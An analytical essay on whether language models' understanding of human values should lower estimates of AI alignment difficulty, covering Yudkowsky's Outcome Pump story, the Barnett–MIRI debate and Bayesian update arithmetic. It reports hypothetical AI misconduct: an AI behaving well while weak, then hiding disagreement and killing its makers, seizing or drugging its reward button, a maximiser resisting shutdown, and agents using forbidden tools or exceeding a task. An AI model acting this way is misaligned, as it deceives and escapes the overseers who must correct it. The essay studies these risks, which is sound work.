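# How much language models' grasp of human values should lower estimates of alignment difficulty

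## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of its founding literature was written before any computer program could discuss right and wrong, and its writers asked how anyone could get human values into a machine at all. Chatbots now discuss ethics fluently and usually do what users mean by their requests. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this should lower estimates of the remaining difficulty.

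### The burning building and the chatbot

People in this debate keep returning to a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the pessimistic case about AI was developed. In the story, the reader is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the reader holds up a photograph, which the pump's scanners match to the mother's body, and sets a rule that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the rule. If the reader forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey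 window and breaks her neck.

Each fix to the rule still allows other bad outcomes, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things the rule omits. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality".

If someone types "get my mother out of that building" into a current chatbot, they get advice to call the fire service, tell the crew which room she is in and stay out of the smoke, even if they don't specify that their mother should come out alive.

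The comparison slightly favors the chatbot, since it only gives advice. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, argued that AI agents, meaning language models with access to tools such as a browser or a payment system, can still carry out requests in ways no reasonable person would accept. They distinguished misreading a request (buying a coffee plantation for someone who wants a cup) from doing what was intended but causing harm in the process (booking a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database). Most of their cases are invented. In one mild real case, the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar, and it found the bug but wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server along the way. They also cited a test in which models under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. That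 result matters more, because the rule was explicit and a failure to guess unspoken wishes cannot explain it.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected to the story on the grounds that people are rescued from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. If an ordinary rescue were 100,000 times as likely as the fatal explosion, a rule that favoured the explosion by 99 to 1 would still leave rescue about 1,000 times as likely. Only a much more extreme rule would make the explosion the likelier outcome. Another commenter replied that the pump samples from physics, not from what a person would expect, and that a tiny disturbance that sets off a chain reaction may be more likely than a fire engine arriving early. A language model starts from plans that people have written down, so its ordinary suggestions are close to what a human rescuer would do. It is much less clear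 that they stay close when somebody optimises hard for a result.

### What the two sides claim

Optimists say that one obstacle to alignment is gone. Matthew Barnett, who has argued this since 2023, gave a careful version of the argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. If people had a function that they could read and use, and that reliably rated how good any state of the world is, they would no longer need to convey all of human value to an AI to align it. They would instead need to make the AI care about that one function, which is far simpler to point to. Barnett argued that language models are progress towards such a function.

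Pessimists answer that the difficulty always lay in making an AI care about human values, not in making it understand them. This answer can be called the caring reply. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, denying that he or MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the story concerns the complexity of what one must get such an AI to *want*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had made a related point in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), arguing that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing the target. Barnett and MIRI's researchers still disagree about whether the older texts support the caring reply.

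On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host put the optimists' case to Soares by asking why it shouldn't give hope that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception. If training works on AI as selection worked on humans, good behaviour in the training environment is weak evidence of what the system will pursue once it has more options. How closely training resembles selection is debatable.

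### The basic terms

A *utility function* assigns a number to every state of the world, with larger numbers for better states. A machine that maximises one estimates what each available action would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected score:

expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

The rule in the wish story works much like a utility function with a single term, the mother's distance from the building. The function gives no weight to her life, so a strong enough maximiser would sacrifice it to get her a few metres further away.

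*Value identification*, or value specification, is the problem of putting human values into an explicit form that people can read and a machine can use. The user of the pump fails to do this. Yudkowsky measured the size of the task by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a thing. The program for a person's values is finite, since a brain is finite, but he argued that it is long and that no slogan such as "maximise happiness" captures those values.

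The *caring problem* is the problem of making an AI act on those values rather than only represent them. "Caring" here means what a system's behaviour reliably aims at, whether or not it has feelings. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that people flourish in a world reshaped by an AI only if the outcome it most prefers, among those it can reach, includes flourishing people. On this view, giving the AI some good values does not secure humanity a proportionate share of the future. Even if the AI cares only a little, it has to care in precisely the right way.

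*Alignment difficulty* is how unlikely it is that future AIs more capable than people will reliably act as intended, given the methods and effort developers are likely to use. Today's chatbots are evidence about this difficulty but do not settle it by themselves.

### How a language model gets its grasp of values

Language models are first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of human writing. During this stage, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions so that the words that actually came next become slightly more probable. A model can predict advice columns, novels and court judgments more easily if it represents what people want, resent and forgive, so these representations form without anyone defining happiness or harm. However, a pretrained model only continues text, and may respond to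 a question with more questions.

Developers then train the model to respond helpfully. They show it examples of good answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that this predictor scores highly. This training can have a large effect. In 2022 OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human labelling with AI judgements based on a short list of principles in plain English. The model also uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers.

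Written principles can also guide robots. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested language models as the "brains" of robots and generated constitutions for them from real-world data. Their best result was an alignment rate of 84.3% on their own benchmark, higher than with no constitution or with human-written ones. The models, which date from early 2025, were still misaligned in roughly one case in six.

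All of this training rewards a model's outputs. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of what people write, and feedback rewards answers that the judge prefers. A system can therefore score well whether it shares the judge's values or has only learned what the judge likes to see.

### Understanding, stating and acting

Arguments about language models often fail to distinguish between understanding what people value, describing it accurately, and acting on it. A skilled swindler understands very well what the victim values and could describe it accurately, but acts against it.

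A system understands human values if it contains enough information to predict human judgements, even if no one else can access that information. To state those values usably, it must also let people extract the judgements, read them, check them and feed them into another machine. A system that lies or stays silent fails this requirement, however much it understands. A system acts on human values if the judgements govern what it does, including when no one is checking and when a shortcut would score better.

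*Value competence* is the ability to judge outcomes and requests roughly as a thoughtful person would, and to state those judgments when asked. It includes understanding human values and much of stating them, but a model that has it may or may not act on those values.

In his exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky used a button to illustrate the gap between stating values and acting on them. He argued that any function that rates outcomes must physically exist somewhere, perhaps as a person who presses a button when things go well. An AI that experiments with what controls the button, he said, will find that drugging the person works, as does building a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that judging an output is generally easier than producing it, and that people can use tools that aren't agents to help the judge stay in control. Both imagined a case in which the machine has access to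 the judge's values, but they disagreed about what it would do with them.

For a chatbot, stating values and acting on them overlap, because answering is itself an action. A model that gives honest advice about the fire has, in that instance, acted on the values it can describe. Barnett relied on this overlap when he wrote that GPT-4 seemed to try, quite straightforwardly, to do what people asked. Stating and acting overlap less when a model has tools and a long task, because it can then describe the right conduct in one message and do something else in the next.

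### Bayes' rule and the size of an update

Saying how much the evidence should move anyone requires a rule for changing one's mind. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1:4. In the form found in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, the calculation is a single multiplication:

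posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a medical test. One patient in five has a certain disease, so the prior odds are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3:4 after a positive result. That is a probability of 3/(3+4), or 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

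Only the ratio of the two percentages matters. If a test came back positive for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, the ratio would be 1, and a positive result would not change the odds that someone is sick. The caring reply can be read as a claim about this ratio: if the pessimists' view predicted chatbots with a good grasp of human values as firmly as the optimists' view did, then the arrival of such chatbots does not change the odds between the two views.

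Changes in percentage points are a poor guide to the strength of evidence. The same positive test moves patients by very different amounts, depending on where they start:

| Probability of disease before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 3:99 | 2.9% | +1.9 |
| 20% | 1:4 | 3:4 | 42.9% | +22.9 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 3:1 | 75% | +25 |
| 95% | 19:1 | 57:1 | 98.3% | +3.3 |

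The evidence is equally strong in every row, which is why Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on an online reference site, recommends taking logarithms of the odds. This turns multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount.

The point matters when people with very different starting views compare their updates. Suppose one person thinks alignment has a 95% chance of failing and another thinks it has a 50% chance, and both halve their odds of failure after seeing what language models can do. The first person's estimate falls to 90.5% and the second's to 33.3%. The pessimist's estimate has moved about a quarter as far in percentage points, even though both gave the evidence the same weight.

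We can multiply the ratios from several pieces of evidence only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. Ten polite chatbots trained by similar methods on similar text, for example, are far from ten independent tests.

### Why P(doom) measures something else

People often discuss a different number, P(doom), which is a person's stated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Definitions of catastrophe vary, from human extinction to much milder disasters. Even with a fixed definition, P(doom) depends on more than alignment difficulty. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book separated three questions that the book had left open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The answer to the last question depends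 heavily on timelines and politics. Misuse also adds to P(doom), since someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to cause a catastrophe without any failure of alignment.

P(doom) can therefore rise while a person's estimate of alignment difficulty falls. Someone might at first put the chance of superhuman AI this century at 50%, the chance that alignment then fails at 60%, and the chance that a misaligned AI then succeeds in a takeover at 80%. Multiplying these gives a 24% risk from misaligned AI. Rapid progress might then persuade this person that superhuman AI is 90% likely, while the good behaviour of language models lowers their estimate of the chance of alignment failure to 45%. With the takeover estimate unchanged, the risk rises to 32%.

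## What was written before language models about knowing and caring

How strongly evidence favors one view over another depends on what proponents of each view expected beforehand. People remember their old predictions badly, so what the pessimists wrote before 2022 is a better guide to their expectations than what they have said since. Three questions matter in reading this earlier work: whether a capable AI would understand what people value, whether anyone could get those values into a usable form in time, and whether the AI would act on them.

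### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy. Developers now train chatbots in a broadly similar way.

Yudkowsky objected by e-mail in May 2003, in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy the criterion, as would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He added that the design would "appear to work" as long as the AI lacked the power to replace humans with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried. So he already thought that an AI with the wrong goal would behave well while it was weak.

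Hibbard replied in 2006 that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay on the dispute, treats this as the majority opinion among laypeople.

The wish story followed in 2007, and it is almost entirely about specification. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand the user, and it pursues exactly what the user enters, so it can't disobey. It also steers away from futures in which the user presses its Regret Button, but a falling beam kills the user before they can reach the button. Yudkowsky turned to motivation only near the end, writing that a safe genie must share "the same values that led you to make the wish".

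In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's proposal and explained why he distrusted learning from examples. He retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all 100 unseen photos correctly but then failed in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

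The story rests on a counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled photo rules out half of the remaining concepts, but after any realistic number of photos, an enormous number still fit the data. For example, a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces fits ordinary photos exactly as well as one that excludes them. Which concept the machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others.

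He then wrote that novices think the task is to coerce an AI into doing what people want, but "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". ("Friendly AI" was his name for AI that is good for humanity.) Critics of the caring reply quote this sentence most. He thought people had to communicate the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully specify. This is the problem of value identification, so it is hard to read the sentence as placing the difficulty only in caring. In the same essay he referred readers to the wish story on the difficulty of describing a concept directly. This fits poorly with his 2024 note, which stressed that the story's example is not about an AI.

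But he did not expect a powerful AI to be confused about people. In the comments he told Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, that a superintelligence would obviously notice the difference between a tiny smiley face and a human smile, though noticing it would not settle which one counted as a positive example. He also expected even a moderately strong unfriendly AI to model human approval accurately, since it would need the model to manipulate people. But its category of things that win approval would include bribes and lies, and it would have no reason to work out what people would want on reflection.

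Parts of the essay now look wrong. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of getting a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games, but networks now learn to play from records of games. In Go, a DeepMind network refined by playing against itself won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source program of the time, without using any search. The alignment researcher Alex Turner asked a language model the smiley-face question, and it answered correctly. A defender of the essay replied that a model trained to please human raters would answer correctly whatever its goals. That is a fair point about motivation, but it doesn't justify the essay's pessimism about learning. The counting argument shows that examples alone can't determine a concept, but not that real networks will pick a strange one, and with everyday concepts they mostly haven't.

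By 2011, Yudkowsky had argued explicitly that an AI could know what people value without caring about it. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, he answered Hibbard's objection that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to bring about a stupid outcome. He argued that calling an outcome stupid only expresses that it ranks low in the speaker's own preferences, so an AI that ranks it high has made no mistake. The paper's title states the other half of his view, that the values the AI needs are complicated.

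### Why the AI's understanding would come too late

If machines came to understand people before they became dangerous, their designers could use that understanding to help specify the machines' goals. The pessimists did not expect the understanding to come first.

In a 2010 discussion, a sceptic could imagine a machine that understood an English sentence but not one that controlled the Earth's destiny. Another participant replied that the second was "only modestly harder" than the first, in the sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush, and that computers had gone from making legal chess moves to beating grandmasters in only a few decades. Yudkowsky wrote "Well said" and hoped to remember the line. The comparison concerns what machines can do rather than alignment, and it allows for a gap of decades, so fluent chatbots do not refute it. But it fits a picture in which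 AI masters language only near the end of its development.

In 2013 Yudkowsky listed five theses that, he wrote, together seemed to imply a "large bounded extra difficulty" in building Friendly AI. One was the complexity of value, so the complexity of what people want was a premise in his case for alignment being hard.

The title of Bensinger's essay of the same year, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, supplied the slogan for the reply that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too dumb to be a threat. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but denied that it would therefore do what they meant. He argued that programmers write only a "seed", a much less capable program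 that improves itself until it becomes the superintelligence, and that the criteria they give the seed determine what the finished system wants. By the time the system could explain what they should have written, it would have no motive to change.

He also considered the shortcut of building a machine that understands language and telling it to be friendly. He thought that getting a machine to understand that instruction fully looked at least as hard as programming friendliness directly, and that linguistic competence was neither clearly the right target nor "easy or solved". Two of his remarks are specific enough to compare with what happened:

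- He warned of trouble if people learned to build a decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist. In language models the two skills arrived at roughly the same time, though whether any model is an excellent ethicist depends on the standard.
- He thought it easy to reward a machine for being smarter and hard to put it in a feedback loop with reality that rewards better answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers now do reward models for their ethical answers. The judge is a human rater or another model, however, so Bensinger could say that reality still isn't marking the answers.

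In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky extended his 2003 prediction. He wrote that many flawed designs would seem to work while the AI was below human level. Near human level, the AI would acquire a motive to hide its disagreement with its makers, and above human level it would kill them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about timing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the task the value-loading problem. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness must define the word, because no programming language contains it, and the definition must ultimately consist of mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom thought that writing out the complete goal by hand was "hopelessly out of reach" for any plausible human value. He also thought designers couldn't wait until the AI was clever enough to grasp their intentions easily, because by then it would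 resist any change to its goals.

Bostrom assumed that an AI would eventually understand human values, but warned that its goals could be fixed before it did. Language models come to understand human values during pretraining, when developers can still change the models at will.

### Value learning and the enchanted broom

In its later technical work, MIRI assumed that machines would have to learn values because nobody could write them down. Both sides of the present dispute can find support in Soares's paper on value learning, which Barnett dates to 2016. Soares wrote in the abstract that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions still might not act on them. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

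No machine at the time could have answered questions about human values. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to Bostrom's arguments, mentions that no AI could then pass a reading comprehension test for six-year-olds.

Also in 2016, Yudkowsky gave a talk on why alignment is hard, in which he told a fable about programmers who give an AI a slightly wrong utility function. In 2017, Soares used a better-known story, Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

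A small calculation shows why a maximiser might behave like the broom. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After ten buckets it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, so its expected score is 0.999. An eleventh bucket might raise that to 0.9995. The score doesn't account for wet floors, so the broom keeps pouring as long as any doubt remains. Being switched off would also lower its expected score, so a clever enough broom would resist that too. Soares concluded that the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and correctly connecting the learned objective to the part of the system that maximises it.

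On Arbital, MIRI's writers defined value identification as pinpointing for an advanced agent which outcomes are valuable, and named the complexity of value as a central difficulty. On another Arbital page, from about 2017, the author (presumably Yudkowsky) wished for a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. He noted that no formal proposal for learning such a function had yet survived criticism.

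MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 is the clearest document of the period, because it addresses all three questions within a few paragraphs. It says that a system might well become smart enough to work out the intended goals, but that this would not be enough, and it illustrates the point with evolution and contraception, as Soares later did on the podcast. It also calls it implausible, perhaps impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, but says that learning could get round this. Machines can learn to identify cats in pictures even though no one can program a rule for doing so, and they might learn values in the same way.

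When language models began to show wide-ranging competence, Yudkowsky did not say he had expected it. In a 2021 conversation, the researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3's abilities counted against his views. Yudkowsky allowed that they were some evidence for the outlook of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had made "something like an advance prediction". But Yudkowsky remained unconvinced that just enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters could produce human-equivalent performance.

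### Barnett's historical argument

Two years later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) used many of these texts to argue that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment somewhat easier than they once did. Readers have often credited him with claims he rejected. In a notice at the top of the post, he denied claiming that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values. He also did not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that value identification was completely solved. When a commenter asked, he denied arguing that alignment was easy and said that the caring problem seemed to be the hard part.

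His positive claim concerned the middle question, usable specification. He argued that MIRI's researchers used to think it would be hard to write an explicit function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an average person, and hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions and usually follows the intention behind a request. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. He concluded that the first task had turned out easier than MIRI had portrayed it, even if the second had not.

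It is possible to check the claim that MIRI held both tasks to be hard against the texts:

| Text | Would a capable AI understand human values? | Is a usable specification hard? | Is acting on it a further problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish story, 2007 | Does not arise | Yes | Only near the end |
| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | Yes, in the comments | Yes, "the real problem" | Not the main one |
| Complex values paper, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
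| Bensinger's essay, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soares's value learning paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Left open | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven texts support the first half of Barnett's claim, and five clearly support the second. People arguing about these questions picked most of the texts, so the sample isn't random, but it is hard to see how anyone could read them and conclude that MIRI thought specification was easy.

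It is less clear how good the specification had to be. Barnett set the bar at ordinary human judgement. Yudkowsky's long-term ideal was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, and no chatbot supplies that. Barnett answered that in the wish story, Yudkowsky measured the task by the judgements that "you would make", which an ordinary person's brain already contains. He also noted that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that by calling alignment lethally difficult he meant the difficulty of building an AI that reliably doesn't kill everyone, not the difficulty of perfection. These answers work well for the wish story and less well for the Arbital page, which called for the true value function "in all its glory".

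Barnett also reinterpreted the slogan about the genie. He pointed out that the AI in Bensinger's essay is devoted to the utility function its programmers wrote, not to what they meant. He was right, and this helps explain why both sides can quote the same pages. In the designs MIRI imagined, the utility function *is* the AI's motivation, so writing the correct function into the machine would also make it care. A writer could therefore call the difficulty "specification" one day and "caring" the next without changing his mind. But people can read a good account of human values in a language model's answers without knowing what drives its behaviour. The distinction between specifying values and making an AI care about them, which made little difference in 2008, therefore became the main point of contention.

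### What MIRI's researchers say they meant

In his reply, Yudkowsky made the same denial as in his later note on the wish story, and said he had held this view since 1996. He said the story was one step in a longer argument. Getting anything into an AI's preferences is unreliable, he argued, and because wishes are complex, what has to be put there is large and detailed rather than a single bit of information. He wrote that MIRI had always been talking about what goes into an AI's preferences, not its predictions.

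Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a view that Barnett had explicitly rejected. The complaint was fair. Barnett added his clearest paragraph on the difference between understanding and specification after the first replies came in, but the version they answered already contained a similar passage. The 2008 essay is an awkward case for the claim about "every instance". In it, Yudkowsky was discussing what an AI would end up wanting, but he said the difficulty was in conveying the concept, and he described the worry about an AI following its own desires as a novice's mistake.

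Soares pointed to the abstract of his value learning paper to show that he was not revising history. He added that he had not chosen the term "value learning", and that many phrases he used for getting an AI to *pursue* value also sound like phrases for getting it to *learn about* value. After Barnett explained himself again, Soares said he could only half see why GPT-4's ethical answers should matter. Barnett asked him to name a moral judgement task that people can do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares offered a test, though he thought it only loosely related to the point. He expected that a model trained on nothing written after 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with an indirect scheme like coherent extrapolated volition.

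Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. He noted that the Arbital entry on value identification is three sentences long and does not make clear whether values are supposed to be pinpointed in the AI's beliefs or in its goals. The cauldron example, he said, illustrated a gap in theory: nobody could write down a goal for even a trivial task that a powerful maximiser could pursue without serious side effects. It was not a forecast that AIs would fail at household chores, which simple programs could already manage in 2016. His account of the example's purpose carries weight because he worked on MIRI's main write-ups of it. He also conceded that one of MIRI's introductions should have been more explicit about the problem of getting a goal into the system.

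Once he understood Barnett's distinction, Bensinger said he did not think MIRI had ever considered a readable value function an important part of the alignment problem. This never-central claim differs from the caring reply, because someone can hold that caring was always a problem, as the texts amply confirm, without holding that specification was never an important one. Barnett replied by quoting the Arbital page on the ideal value function, which says that such a function would probably solve "the whole problem". The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because "the whole problem" may mean only the whole of value identification. The 2013 theses and Soares's two places for critical work are better evidence against Bensinger.

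A year later Barnett said that he still believed what he had written but had written it carelessly. He restated the point with less history. He argued that human values need not be simple, but that developers now had an explicit representation of them that was easy to use. It could supply clear feedback for training other systems, in place of crude proxies that miss most of what people care about.

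In a later review of the post, Martin Randall thought the whole community had changed its mind, not just MIRI. In his account, people around 2007 believed that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before the result was of any use. By 2023, he thought, a safe tool could do a decent job of it. He found Yudkowsky's note on the wish story implausible and did not accept that an author's later statement settles what an old text meant. He also observed that middle-aged people, himself included, find it hard to notice that they have changed their minds.

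Randall did not think the complexity of value thesis was mistaken. Yudkowsky had traced human values to evolution, which would make them much less complex than the human genome. Randall estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times bigger than the genome, so it is not surprising that the model has room for human values. Only a very small model with an accurate grasp of human values would count against the thesis.

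### A stronger claim, and what the texts predicted

In 2026, some optimists went further than Barnett, arguing that nearly all discussion of alignment before about 2022 assumed, openly or not, that people could not convey their values to a computer. Their best evidence is that no reviewer of Bostrom's book objected that programmers could already define happiness. That objection would have been wrong in 2014, because programmers could not do so then.

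It is too sweeping as an account of what the older writers assumed. Hibbard's whole proposal in 2001 was to convey values by training. In its agenda, MIRI compared learning values to learning to recognise cats, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested building agents that do whatever their overseer would approve of. The contraception argument even starts from a machine that has already worked out what its designers want. The texts better support a narrower claim, that most of these writers assumed nobody could convey human values to a machine *before it became too powerful to correct*.

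The pessimists stated the caring reply in advance, so they did not invent it to explain away GPT-4. It appears in Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, Bensinger's 2013 essay, Soares's abstract and the 2017 agenda, and in 2003 Yudkowsky was already predicting that a weak AI with bad goals would behave well. In 2007 and 2008, though, he mostly emphasised specification.

The pessimists did not predict that AI would have a usable grasp of human values so early. Expecting a superintelligence to understand people is a different forecast from expecting a chatbot to explain ethics while it still struggles with much of science. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI. The pessimists therefore can't claim that their view made such chatbots certain, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only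 if the optimists were equally surprised.

Only some of the arguments assumed that AI would lack that competence. Bostrom needed this assumption to show that designers could not wait for the AI to understand them, and Bensinger needed it to show that they could get no help in writing the seed. Both arguments are weaker now. The contraception argument never used the assumption, so language models' grasp of human values has not changed its strength since 2017.

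## What probability theory requires when one of several obstacles falls

MIRI's older texts mostly treat specifying human values and making an AI act on them as two hard problems. If alignment requires solving both, then solving the first must raise the chance of success, even if the second is as hard as before. How much the chance rises depends on how likely a solution to the first seemed beforehand. The probabilities below are illustrative, except where a named person gave them.

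### Success as a product

The two problems that Barnett separated in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* supply the first two factors of a simple model, and a third covers everything else that has to go right:

P(success) = P(identification) × P(caring given identification) × P(everything else given both)

Here "identification" means that people obtain a usable account of human values in time, and "caring" means that the AI acts on that account. The model describes *conjunctive difficulty*, in which developers must solve several separate problems to succeed. If they have a 50% chance of solving each of three independent problems, they have only a 12.5% chance of solving all three, even though no single problem looks hopeless.

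The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains the multiplication in terms of proportions. Identification succeeds in some share of possible worlds, and caring also succeeds in some fraction of those. The rule does not assume the two are independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes for a similar formula about catastrophe. But the second factor must be the chance of caring *in worlds where identification has succeeded*, which may differ from the chance of caring overall.

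If people then learn that identification has succeeded, the first factor becomes 1. The other factors already assumed this, so they stay the same, and the new chance of success is the old one divided by P(identification). With the last factor set to 1 for simplicity, three people might update like this:

| View before the evidence | P(identification) | P(caring given identification) | Success before | Success after | Ratio | Change in points |
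|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems look hard | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 2 | +5 |
| Only caring looks hard | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.05 | +0.5 |
| Caring looks fairly likely | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 60% | 2 | +30 |

The ratio depends only on P(identification), but the change in points also depends on the other factors, since it equals (1 − P(identification)) multiplied by all of them. So the person who thought both problems were hard is right to say that the chance of failure only fell from 95% to 90%, and an optimist is also right to say that the chance of success doubled.

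A pessimist can defend a small update by arguing either that identification was always very likely, which makes the ratio close to 1, or that caring is extremely unlikely. If P(caring given identification) is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability of success rises from 0.5% to 1%, which is only half a percentage point but still a doubling. Only the first defence implies that the evidence was weak, and it is hard to reconcile with texts that describe specification as a major difficulty.

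### The same update as a likelihood ratio

Another way to do the calculation is to use Bayes' rule to compare the hypotheses that alignment is hard and that it is easy. Suppose someone starts at odds of 19 to 1 for "hard", or 95%. They think value competence had a 0.4 probability of appearing as early as it did if alignment is hard, and 0.8 if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so the odds fall to 9.5 to 1 and the probability of "hard" falls to 90.5%. Someone else with the same prior might put the two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.95. Their odds fall only to 18 to 1, or 94.7%.

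The product model follows the same rule. The person who gave identification 0.5 and caring 0.1 starts with a 5% chance of success, or odds of 1:19. If alignment succeeds, identification must have succeeded, because alignment requires it. If alignment fails, identification still succeeds 47% of the time, because caring alone fails in 45 of the 95 percentage points of failure. The likelihood ratio for success is therefore 1/0.47, or about 2.1. This moves the odds to 1:9, which is the same 10% as before.

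Ratios of odds and ratios of probabilities can differ a lot when success isn't rare. A rise from 30% to 60% doubles the probability but multiplies the odds by 3.5. Anyone comparing two people's updates should use the same measure for both.

The answer also depends on how precisely one describes the observation. On either view, AI was almost certain to understand human values eventually, so that observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A better description includes how early the usable answers arrived, because the timing is what the pessimists did not predict.

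"Hard" is a vague hypothesis, so its likelihood is difficult to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even vague hypotheses may allow reasonable upper and lower bounds on a likelihood ratio. If the ratio for "hard" is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.8, a prior of 95% falls to between 90.5% and 93.8%. That range is still useful because it rules out both no update and a collapse of the pessimistic view.

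How far the estimate should fall also depends on why someone thought alignment was hard. Suppose a pessimist's 95% consists of 30 points for worlds where specifying human values is very hard and 65 points for worlds where only getting a model to care about them is. Suppose also that early competence with human values has a probability of 0.1 in the worlds where specification is very hard and 0.8 in all others, including those where alignment is easy. Observing that competence lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 95% to 93.2%. If specification had accounted for 60 of the 95 points, the probability would have fallen to 89.5%. The likelihood of the evidence given that alignment is hard is an average over the reasons for believing it is hard, weighted by how much each contributed to the original estimate, so a pessimist can't choose this likelihood freely after seeing the evidence.

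### When one cause affects both obstacles

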